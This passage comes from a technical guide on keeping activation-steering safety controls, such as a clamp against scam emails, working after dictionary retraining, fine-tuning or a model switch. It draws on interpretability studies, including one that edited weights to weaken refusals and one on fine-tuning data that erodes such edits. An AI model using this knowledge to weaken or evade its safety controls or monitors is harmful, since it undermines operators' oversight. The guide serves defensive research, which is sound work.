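| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, has learned thresholds. The table supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking of ReLU and TopK, but it also shows that the most reproducible dictionary leaves the most variance unexplained. More training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionary, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

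Stable features account for most of the reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features, removing stable ones harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction far more, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. The labels showed that unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammar, such as "so as to". GPT-5, a language model, could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

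An unstable feature may still be useful for steering. The test measured the loss from removing features on ordinary text, where a feature for scam emails would rarely be active, however well it steers. Rare features are also less likely to return. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between counterparts for the rarest group of features, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. If features for dangerous requests are rare in the training text, their chance of reappearing may be well below 0.75.

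### Why an unstable feature is not simply noise

A direction can be missing from a new dictionary even if the new features cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose three old features point along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second training run might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These are also perpendicular and span the same space, but the highest cosine between any old and new feature is 0.67, so a matching threshold of 0.7 would find no match for any of the old features.

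Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the main dimensions they occupied in one dictionary accounted well for the unstable features in another. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on this data nearly always recovered the other 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This experiment shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

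A feature's disappearance from the retrained dictionary is weak evidence about the model. An operator who searched only the new labels might wrongly conclude that the model had no usable direction for the behaviour.

### What to clamp

When two candidate features work equally well and have similar side effects, the builder should choose the more stable one. To measure stability, the builder can train a few extra dictionaries with different seeds before choosing. Five are enough to expose most unreliable features, since a feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each dictionary has a 3% chance of appearing in all five. Each extra dictionary needs as much training data as the main one, because Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that training on less data would make many features look less stable than they are.

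Controls that use several features are more exposed. If a control needs five features to reappear, and each has an independent chance of 0.75, the chance that all five do is

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

This is only an illustration, because some features are much more likely to return than others. If five stable features were independent, the chance that all of them return would be at least 0.95⁵, or 77%. If one of the five is unstable, the chance that all of them return is at most 5%, whatever the other four are. The features in a control may also not be independent. Five features about fraud, for example, might share a small part of the activation space, where a new run could replace them all at once.

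The spread also changes the odds over several retrainings. If every feature had an independent 0.75 chance of returning at each retraining, the chance that all five features in a set return in two successive retrainings would be about 6%. If instead three quarters of features always return and the rest never do, five randomly chosen features still have about a 24% chance of all returning the first time, but a set that does so will return every time after that.

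The combined direction of several features may be more stable than the list of features. When *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew new contrast prompts for Gemma-2-2B, the selected connections between features overlapped by only 58% to 77%, but the combined steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. The test used the same dictionary throughout, so it is only indirect evidence about retraining, but it suggests comparing the old and new combined vectors before concluding that a control has been lost.

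### A matching direction with different activations

Cosine similarity doesn't show whether two features are active on the same tokens. This matters when clamping a feature to zero, because the clamp removes an amount of the feature's direction equal to the activation the encoder computes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a model, separately removed its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. The match passed if the difference between the changes was at most half as large as the change from removing the original feature.

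The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images, and each of the three settings had five dictionaries. Between 12% and 70% of matched features passed, depending on the setting, but none passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 still failed.

Li also gives a check that needs only the activations at the layer being edited. Let c be the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ the cosine of the two features' activations across many tokens, and r the size of the new activations relative to the old, with decoder directions of length 1. The layer error is

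1 + r² − 2rcρ

and a match passes if this is at most 0.25. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.95, the error is about 0.20, so the match passes. If ρ falls to 0.85, the error is about 0.39 and it fails, although the directions are as close as before. Even with the best possible r, the error can't go below 1 − (cρ)², so the product cρ must be at least 0.87. A feature that only just meets the usual threshold of 0.7 can never pass, even if it is active on exactly the right tokens.

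On the first set of test images, this check gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One pair kept passing the check but failing at the model's output, even on new images. A layer check can therefore narrow the list of candidates, but the operator still has to run the rest of the model on the final one.

Combining new features rarely recovered a lost one. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the new features to the old feature's effect at the layer, but this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in the worst setting. A weighted sum can easily reproduce the old feature's direction, because a large dictionary has more features than the activation vector has dimensions, but it is hard to reproduce when and how strongly the old feature was active.

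Some controls depend less on this. Additive steering depends only on the directions. If a feature's activation ranges from 0 to 5, clamping it to 50 adds 45 to 50 units on every token, and encoder errors hardly change that amount. Li's results come from image models, and nobody has shown that the pass rates are similar for text. But the formula applies to any dictionary, and a team can compute it on the text sample it saved with the original feature.

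### Can training make features return?

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal dictionaries, in which each decoder direction is a weighted average of fixed reference points found by clustering the model's activations. They reported much better agreement between training runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that this agreement came from starting both runs with identical decoder directions, so the distance between them was zero before any training.

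When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal runs different starting weights, the runs converged more slowly than ordinary TopK dictionaries. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, the average distance to the nearest counterpart (one minus the cosine) was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary ones. A second experiment gave ordinary dictionaries the shared starting point:

| Dictionary on Pythia-160M | Distance between runs | FVU |
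| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 6.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 24.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 8.6% |

The shared start worked better without the archetypal constraint, and the constraint also made reconstruction much worse. The experiments covered one layer of one language model and a small set of images, and did not include a search for better settings. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal dictionaries on text.

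When two dictionaries start from the same weights, their agreement is weak evidence that the features are real units of the model, because the two runs didn't find them independently. But an operator may only need features to carry over from one dictionary to the next. Starting the new dictionary from the old one's weights could keep many features in place, though these experiments didn't test whether a steering control would survive. Shared seeds can also make public dictionaries look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every dictionary in that collection had started from the same seed.

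The same study explains that cosine comparisons can mislead because activations often have a large average component, and directions that contain it look similar whatever else they represent. The cluster centres for Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to almost zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Before trusting a match, a team should check that random pairs of features in its dictionaries have a cosine close to zero.

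**Aligned training.** In an ordinary dictionary, nothing forces a feature's encoder and decoder directions to agree. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require their dot product to equal 1 for every feature. Training adjusts a free vector z, and the encoder direction is

e = z + ((1 − z · d) / ‖d‖²) d

For d = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and z = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), z · d is 0.7, so the formula adds 0.3 times d and gives e = (0.5, 0.68, 0.74). The dot product of e and d is 1.

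On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 features, this constraint kept dictionaries from different seeds closer to each other throughout training. It also removed nearly all dead features and generally improved reconstruction. The constraint makes clamps easier to verify too. Adding (c − a)d to the activations changes the feature's pre-ReLU value by exactly c − a, so a feature that was already active has a value of c after the clamp. An ordinary dictionary doesn't guarantee this. The method adds no settings and looks like a sensible default for a new dictionary, but the tests covered only two fairly small models, and higher average agreement doesn't guarantee that any particular feature will return.

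Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a short training run on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Its results on other tests were close to the ordinary dictionary's, some better and some worse. The method needed only a modest number of source dictionaries, but each requires a full training run. Some selected features also became less reproducible during the final training, so a team that needs a particular feature has to check it afterwards.

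**Replacing the encoder.** *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) drops the encoder and searches for the best set of activations separately for each token. Across two small language models and two image models, matching features from dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average decoder cosine of 0.84 and an average activation correlation of 0.78. The cosine was about 2% higher than the best existing method's, and the correlation about 13% higher. Given Li's results, the gain in activation correlation matters more for clamps. But each reading now takes an iterative calculation instead of one pass through an encoder, which could be too slow for a live service.

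### Keeping the old direction

All of these methods raise the chance that a usable counterpart exists. Keeping the old direction avoids the search and requires storing only one vector and, for a clamp, the old encoder. If a control already works and the model hasn't changed, keeping the old direction is better unless the new feature clearly does better on the same tests. Retraining the dictionary would also leave the model's own neurons unchanged, since they are part of the model. The old direction still has three problems.

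A service that clamps with the old encoder and monitors with the new dictionary has to run both, and the clamp can change the monitor's readings. If the control adds 5 units of the old direction d, the pre-activation of a new feature with encoder direction e′ changes by 5(e′ · d). With a dot product of 0.4, an active feature rises by 2 and might set off an alarm, even though the user's request didn't cause the increase. The monitor should read the activations before the control edits them, or the team should set the alarm thresholds with the control switched on.

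The new dictionary has no label for the old direction, so a reviewer has to rely on the saved prompts, examples and test results. The new dictionary can still help to find other features that promote scam emails, but failing to find any is weak evidence that none exist, because each dictionary in Paulo and Belrose's nine runs contained many features that the others lacked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true list of features. Reviewers who find no dangerous feature should therefore report how many dictionaries they searched.

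**Thresholds.** A ceiling of 10 on the old feature may not suit the new one, whose activations may be on a different scale. To choose a new ceiling, a team can run both encoders on the same text. Suppose the old feature exceeds 10 on 2,000 of a million tokens, and the new feature exceeds 6 on the same number. Setting the new ceiling at 6 keeps the rate of intervention the same. But if only 1,500 of the tokens are the same, the new clamp misses 500 of the 2,000 tokens that the old one caught and acts on 500 that the old one left alone. The team has to look at both groups before it switches, since the missed tokens may come from the scam requests that the control was built to stop.

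## Re-testing after the model is fine-tuned

When only the dictionary changes, an operator can keep the saved direction, and the old test results still hold. After fine-tuning, the operator can no longer rely on those results, even with the same direction. Suppose the company behind the email service fine-tunes its model on a year of customer-support chats. The scam control still has the same direction, encoder and strength, but the activations it edits and the layers that respond to the edit have changed.

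Fine-tuning can break the control in two ways, and each needs its own test. The old feature dictionary may no longer identify features correctly in the tuned model, which affects only clamps, or the same change to the activations may no longer have the same effect on what the model writes.

### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat models

Most commonly, a developer fine-tunes a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. In 2024, interpretability researchers trained a separate dictionary on the middle layer of each version of Mistral-7B, then applied each dictionary to the other version.

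| Dictionary trained on | Used on | Variance explained | Added prediction loss (nats per token) | Features active per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Base | 68.1% | 0.12 | 95 |
| Chat | Chat | 69.2% | 0.08 | 101 |
| Base | Chat | 60.9% | 0.10 | 126 |
| Chat | Base | 52.6% | 0.28 | 72 |

On the chat model, the base dictionary added only 0.02 nats more than the chat model's own dictionary. Results for a smaller model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, were similar. The other measurements are less reassuring for someone who wants to clamp a feature. The base dictionary missed 39% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 31% for the chat dictionary. It also had 126 features active on an average token, up from 95 on the base model, so some features must have become active where they used to be inactive.

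These figures come from a general collection of text. Both dictionaries did much worse on the chat model's responses to instructions. The base dictionary explained 50% of the variance and added 0.33 nats to the loss, while the chat model's own dictionary explained 54% and added 0.30. A control often runs on text like this, so a re-test should use the service's own chats.

The table also leaves out the fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly newlines and the start-of-text marker, whose activation vectors were more than three times the average length. Neither dictionary could reconstruct these vectors in the other model. With these tokens included, the base dictionary explained only 32% of the variance in the chat model. Newlines appear in most chat answers, so the feature readings a clamp relies on may be badly wrong there. An operator can exempt tokens whose vectors exceed a set length, but then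 has to check that the control still works without them.

On Gemma v1 2B, the dictionaries didn't transfer between the base and chat models. The failure was traced to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. Comparing weights requires no test prompts, so it is a useful first check.

A dictionary that no longer fits can be repaired with little additional training. The researchers trained Mistral's base dictionary further on the chat model's activations, using 5 million tokens from the same general collection of text. The updated dictionary explained 65% of the variance, outliers included, compared with 69% for a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

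### A good average can hide a poor fit for refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked how well a base model's dictionaries fit its chat version for refusal, a behaviour that matters to safety. They took public dictionaries for five middle layers of the base Gemma-2-2B, trained them further on a large set of chats, and used both the original and the retrained dictionaries on the chat model.

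The base and retrained dictionaries were about equally good on ordinary text. On the chat model's answers, the base dictionaries added about 0.13 to 0.18 nats, while the retrained ones added 0.02 to 0.04. Yeo and colleagues consider this gap unimportant for their work because they search for features in the prompt. The gap probably matters more for a control that also runs while the model writes.

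They also tested how well each dictionary reconstructs the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original was 0.98 for the retrained dictionaries and 0.86 for the base ones. About a quarter of the squared length of the base dictionaries' reconstruction is therefore perpendicular to the refusal direction, compared with 4% for the retrained ones.

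A likely reason is that the model learned to refuse mainly during fine-tuning, so the base dictionary was trained on few refusal activations. If so, an old dictionary may fit worst on the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which is often the behaviour a safety control needs. The cosines don't show how well individual features steer, though. Yeo and colleagues leave the search for better refusal features in the retrained dictionaries to future work.

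### Small changes in activations, large changes in features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how quickly feature readings drift. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and kept the public dictionaries for the original model fixed. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the fourth, calling software tools, had 50. Chopra ran the same held-out texts through the model before and after training and compared the activations at three of its 26 layers.

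The first number in each table cell is the average cosine similarity between the old and new activation vectors. The second is the similarity between the old and new lists of feature activations, computed with a dictionary of 262,000 features.

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical inference | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School arithmetic | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
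| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The activation vectors look almost unchanged, but the features the dictionary extracts from them differ a lot, especially in the late layer. This is partly because a cosine of 0.96 is a bigger change than it sounds. Two vectors of length 100 with that cosine are 28 units apart. The dictionaries also have thresholds, which can amplify small changes. If a feature has a threshold of 5 and its value before the threshold falls from 6 to 4.5, its activation drops from 6 to zero.

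Much of the drift came early in fine-tuning. Feature similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.740 after 400 examples of logical inference, and to 0.873 after only 50 examples of tool calls. An operator therefore needs to re-test even after a short fine-tuning run.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changes early layers more than late ones. The evidence for this is weak. Chopra counts 30 disturbed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method takes the top ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts only show that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

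All of these similarities are averages over many features, in one small model, whereas a control depends on one feature or a few. An operator can check the chosen feature directly by running a saved text sample through both models with the old encoder. Li's layer error, which compares a feature with its match in another dictionary, works here too. Since the decoder direction is the same, it becomes

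1 + r² − 2rρ

where r is the size of the new readings relative to the old, and ρ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of readings. If the readings are 20% larger and ρ is 0.9, the error is 1 + 1.44 − 2.16 = 0.28, just above Li's limit of 0.25. A high error shows that the clamp now acts differently on the same text. It doesn't show whether the encoder is misreading the tuned model or whether the concept really has become stronger, so the operator has to look at some of the tokens where the readings differ.

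Narrow fine-tuning may shift readings even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that it leaves strong biases in a model's activations. The difference between the old and tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of random text was enough to reveal the subject of the training data. If fine-tuning adds a constant shift δ to the activations, the reading of a feature with encoder direction e changes by e · δ wherever the feature is active. If e · δ = 1.5, a ceiling of 10 takes effect where the old reading was 8.5. The operator can estimate the shift on ordinary chats and subtract it before the encoder runs.

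### Five rounds of retraining

A deployed model may be trained several more times, and the changes can add up. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds. Each round used about 5 million tokens written by the model's previous version. They trained a control copy of each model on the same amount of real text.

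They either kept the original dictionary frozen or trained it further on each new version of the model. Compared with the control, the frozen dictionary got steadily worse on Pythia. On Gemma, it held up well at layer 5, moderately at layer 12 and badly at layer 19, which fits Chopra's finding that late layers drift most. Further training removed nearly all of the extra reconstruction error in both models.

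Gupte and colleagues then tested whether single features were still useful for 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or a programming language. For each task, they trained simple classifiers on the one, two or five features that best separated the classes, and another on all the features.

In Pythia, classifiers that used only a few features remained worse than the control's even after the dictionary adapted, and those that used a single feature lost the most. Classifiers that used every feature lost almost nothing, so the information was still in the dictionary but spread over more features. In Gemma, further training mostly repaired the loss, and two other tests, which removed features and measured the effect on classifiers, gave mixed results.

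As with retrained dictionaries, different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations. Suppose one concept has direction (1, 0) and an unrelated concept has direction (0, 1). On some token the first is active at 4 and the second is inactive, so the activation vector is (4, 0). An adapted dictionary might instead learn the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which rebuild (4, 0) just as well when both features are active at 2.83.

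Clamping the first feature to zero removes the concept completely with the old dictionary, but with the new one it leaves (2, −2). Half of the concept remains, and the vector has also moved two units along the unrelated direction. An operator who adapts a dictionary therefore has to test the feature's effect again, even if the reconstruction looks good.

The study is a harsh test because few operators would release a model that had deteriorated as much as these did. By the fifth round, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. But Gupte and colleagues report the damage relative to the control, so any harm that training on real text did to the dictionary cancels out. The results therefore don't show how much ordinary fine-tuning would damage the dictionary. Each line of models also comes from a single training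 run.

An operator can directly measure how stale a dictionary has become after fine-tuning. Gupte and colleagues define staleness as the frozen dictionary's reconstruction error minus that of an ideally adapted one. For Mistral-7B, using the chat model's own dictionary as a stand-in for the adapted one gives a staleness of about 8 percentage points of variance (39% minus 31%).

### Finding what the fine-tuning changed

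Comparing two separate dictionaries mixes up changes in the model with differences between training runs. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one joint dictionary for both models. It reads the activations of the old and the tuned model on the same token and gives each feature a single activation but two decoder directions, one per model. With u as the old model's activation vector and v as the tuned model's,

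aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · u + fᵢ · v + bᵢ)

û = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … and v̂ = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + …

plus a constant vector in each sum. Here eᵢ and fᵢ are the feature's encoder directions, and pᵢ and qᵢ are its decoder directions in the old and tuned models. The lengths of the decoder directions show where the feature exists:

sᵢ = ‖qᵢ‖ / (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models share the feature, a value near 1 means it is new in the tuned model, and a value near 0 means the tuned model has lost it. For example, lengths of 0.1 and 1.9 give 0.95. For a shared feature, a low cosine similarity between pᵢ and qᵢ means its direction has changed.

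To update a steering control after fine-tuning, the operator would first train a crosscoder, a new dictionary built from the activations of both the original and tuned models. Each of its features has one direction for each model. The operator would look for a feature whose direction in the original model closely matches the saved one, as when matching a retrained dictionary. That feature's direction in the tuned model is then a candidate for steering it. The operator would still have to choose a steering strength and run a full set of tests.

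Crosscoders can also make shared features look specific to one model. The training penalty usually grows with the lengths of both models' decoder directions, so training can reduce it by shrinking one model's direction to zero, even when the concept is still weakly present in that model. Researchers described this problem in 2025 and found that limiting the number of active features, instead of penalising their strength, largely avoids it. A crosscoder alone is therefore not enough evidence that fine-tuning has deleted a feature.

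A simpler comparison uses one ordinary dictionary on both models. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe how their team at OpenAI investigated fine-tuning that had made a model misbehave. The team first selected the features whose activations differed most between the original and fine-tuned models, then tested those features by sampling many answers. An operator can use the same list to see whether fine-tuning has strengthened features related to fraud, including some that the control doesn't touch.

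Anthropic compares this kind of work, called model diffing, to the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so that they don't have to reread the rest. The comparison is less apt for a steering control, because a feature can keep the same direction and activations but lose its effect if the later layers have learned to respond to it differently.

### Does the steered behaviour survive?

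Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied this with steering that they had written into the weights. One of their edits made answers shorter. They found a direction for brevity by comparing activations on prompts with and without a request to be brief, then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream. Where a matrix would have added a vector h, it now adds

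h + a(d · h)d

with d the brevity direction, scaled to length 1, and a the strength. If h contains 3 units of the direction and a is 0.5, the edit adds another 1.5. It adds nothing if h has no component along d, so this kind of edit can strengthen a tendency but can't create one.

A second edit weakened the models' refusals. Refusals are easy to count, and ordinary training data tends to restore them, which makes this edit a demanding test of durability.

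They applied each edit to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used about 262,000 instructions with answers. Reinforcement learning used prompts from a public dataset and a separate model that scored the answers. They then measured the average length of brief answers to 300 prompts and the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refused.

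The preservation score gives the share of the steering effect that remains:

P = (original − tuned) / (original − steered)

"Original" is the value before steering, "steered" the value with the edit in place, and "tuned" the value after the steered model has gone through training. For Qwen3-14B, the average answer was 30.8 tokens long originally, 17.1 with the edit and 26.8 after supervised fine-tuning, so

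P = (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 4.0 / 13.7 ≈ 0.29

A score of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the model behaves as it did before steering. A score above 1 means that training has pushed the model further in the steered direction.

| Model | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement | Refusal, supervised | Refusal, reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
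| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.03 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Reinforcement learning left both effects almost intact. After supervised fine-tuning, the models kept an average of 0.73 of the brevity effect. Three kept the whole effect or more, while the other two kept little or none, so an operator can't predict from one model what will happen in another. The Qwen result looks worse than it is, because its answers were short to begin with and grew by only about 10 tokens, but SOLAR's answers went from 72 tokens back to 128.

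Glass and colleagues warn that the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better. They think it matters more how strongly the training pushes against the steered behaviour. The edit had cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and after supervised fine-tuning it rose to 61%. By their estimate, only about 0.1% of the supervised examples (around 260) contained a refusal. The reinforcement learning prompts also favoured refusal, but the signal was much weaker. The team did not vary the number of refusals in the data, so it is unknown how many it takes to undo an edit.

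The scam control may be vulnerable in the same way, since it suppresses an ability the model still has. A few hundred examples of pushy or deceptive sales emails in a large fine-tuning set could weaken it. Searching the data for such examples before training takes much less work than discovering the problem afterwards.

### Choosing the right baseline

The preservation score has a weakness, because fine-tuning can change a behaviour in unsteered models too. When Glass and colleagues put the unedited models through the same reinforcement learning, the models' average answer shrank from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. The edited models' answers averaged 59.4 tokens after training, so the edit accounted for a difference of 36.5 tokens, compared with 47.1 before. By this measure, about 77% of the effect survived, not 103%.

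A preservation score can also understate how much of an edit survives fine-tuning. SOLAR's score for refusal was −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that nothing was left of the edit. But the same training raised the unedited model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited model ended at 62%. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points was about 30% of the original 56. To measure what steering still contributes, an operator should compare the steered model with an unsteered one that has had the same fine-tuning.

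### Behaviour can return while the edit stays in place

One might expect fine-tuning to restore a behaviour by reversing the edit. Glass and colleagues tested this by comparing E, the change that the edit made to the weights, with U, the change that training made afterwards. Treating both as long lists of numbers, the share of the edit that training cancelled is

−(U · E) / ‖E‖²

Suppose the edit is E = (10, 0) and training then changes the weights by U = (−0.05, 3). The reversed share is 0.5 / 100, or 0.5%, although training also moved the weights by 3 units perpendicular to the edit.

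Across the 20 runs, training reversed an average of 0.09% of the edit and at most 0.79%, even in runs where most of the behaviour came back. Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions, but almost none of that change was back towards the original weights. The model must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which the team did not identify. They measured only the matrices that contained the edit, so the changes responsible could be in other parts of the model.

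An operator can therefore verify a control only by testing the model's behaviour, not by checking that the edit is still in the weights. Steering along the same direction again may not help if the recovered behaviour no longer depends on that direction. Glass and colleagues consider this likely but did not test it.

### How far this applies to steering at run time

The results apply only partly to most of the controls discussed so far, which edit activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. An edit to the weights is active throughout fine-tuning, so the model can learn to work around it. A run-time control is usually switched off during fine-tuning, in which case training doesn't push the model to work around the direction in the same way. Training may still change the direction by accident, or strengthen the unwanted behaviour until the control's original strength is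 too low. If a developer trains the model with the control switched on, the situation is much closer to the one in the study.

A run-time control is also easier to repair, since the operator can compute a new direction and strength for the fine-tuned model. For this reason, Glass and colleagues recommend a run-time control over editing the weights wherever the operator can intervene at run time. Their models were fairly small, and they fine-tuned every weight. They expect the edit to persist under LoRA as well, which is more common in practice, but they did not test this.

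Since the direct evidence is thin, the operator has to measure the effect for each control. This takes four sets of answers to the same prompts, from the old and the tuned model, each with and without steering. Suppose the results on 200 requests for scam emails are:

| | Scam emails without steering | Scam emails with steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 40 | 6 |
| Tuned model | 70 | 24 |

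Steering prevented 34 scam emails in the old model and 46 in the tuned one, so its effect grew to 1.35 times the original. But the service now writes four times as many scam emails as before. A preservation score alone would have missed this because it measures only the effect of steering. In this example the steering still works, but fine-tuning made the model more likely to write scams. Stronger steering might help, though it would cause more side effects. It makes more sense to start with the training data.

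If steering had instead prevented fewer scam emails than before, the operator would next run the saved contrast sets through the tuned model and compute a new difference of means. If the new vector points in nearly the same direction as the old one, the later layers have probably become less responsive, and a different strength may be enough. If the two vectors point in very different directions, the model probably represents the behaviour differently now, and the operator has to choose the feature again.

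When a model is fine-tuned repeatedly, each test result also needs to be compared with the result from the first approved version. A control that loses 5% of its remaining effect in each of five rounds loses about 23% in total, although no single round's loss looks alarming.

### Steering with neurons

Part of this work disappears if a control doesn't need a dictionary. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, simple units that each compute one number. A neuron multiplies that number, its activation n, by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream:

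x + n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …

The sum has the same form as a dictionary's reconstruction, so an operator can steer with the vector w as if it were a decoder direction. Researchers moved away from neurons partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that this objection is weaker than it seems. Their study, done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

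One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the word when its activation is negative, so raising its activation would push the model away from "John". Builders have to test a neuron's effect before trusting its label, just as they do with features.

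*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applies this to safety. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activate them and by what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples or further training. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers, so a classifier would probably be better for deciding when to steer.

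Neurons are easy to track through fine-tuning because training starts from the old weights. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is still the same unit afterwards, so no one has to search for its counterpart. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They used this to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with its earlier version.

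*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports related results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than most of those in the steering studies. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the computation seems to depend on a small number of strong activations. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish text that strongly activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions, and clamping such a neuron would have side effects that its description might not cover.

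A fine-tuned model can reuse a neuron's function even though fine-tuning has changed the neuron's vector w, the inputs that activate it, or the response of later layers. The operator can check w without running any prompts by comparing the old and new vectors in the weights. To check which inputs activate the neuron, the operator can run the saved text sample through both models, without a dictionary that might distort the result. Changes in the later layers only show up in the model's answers, so a neuron control needs the same four-way comparison as any other control.

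## Moving the control to a different model

If the company behind the email service switches to a separately trained model, it can't use its saved scam direction until someone works out how the two models' activations correspond.

### Why the direction can't be copied

Separately trained models store the same concept along different directions, and their activation vectors often differ in size. For example, these vectors have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. Even when the sizes match, a direction copied from one model will probably be almost perpendicular to the direction for the same concept in the other, so steering with it would be much like steering with a random vector.

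The two spaces may still have a similar structure. Models that learn from similar text have to represent many of the same things, and if each model stores concepts as directions, a simple formula might convert one space into the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map is enough for models that share training data and a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. An affine map is a matrix M plus a constant vector p, the offset:

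h_new ≈ M h_old + p

Here h_old and h_new are the two models' activation vectors on the same text.

### The procedure

Published methods differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. **Run both models on the same text** and record their activations. Bello and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. **Pair the layers.** The simplest rule is to match layers at the same relative depth. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead chose the layer of the second model whose activations were most closely linearly related to those of the first.
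3. **Fit the map** by choosing the M and p that make the average of ‖M h_old + p − h_new‖² as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large entries in M.
4. **Send the direction through the map.**
5. **Reset the strength**, because the new model's activations may be much larger or smaller.
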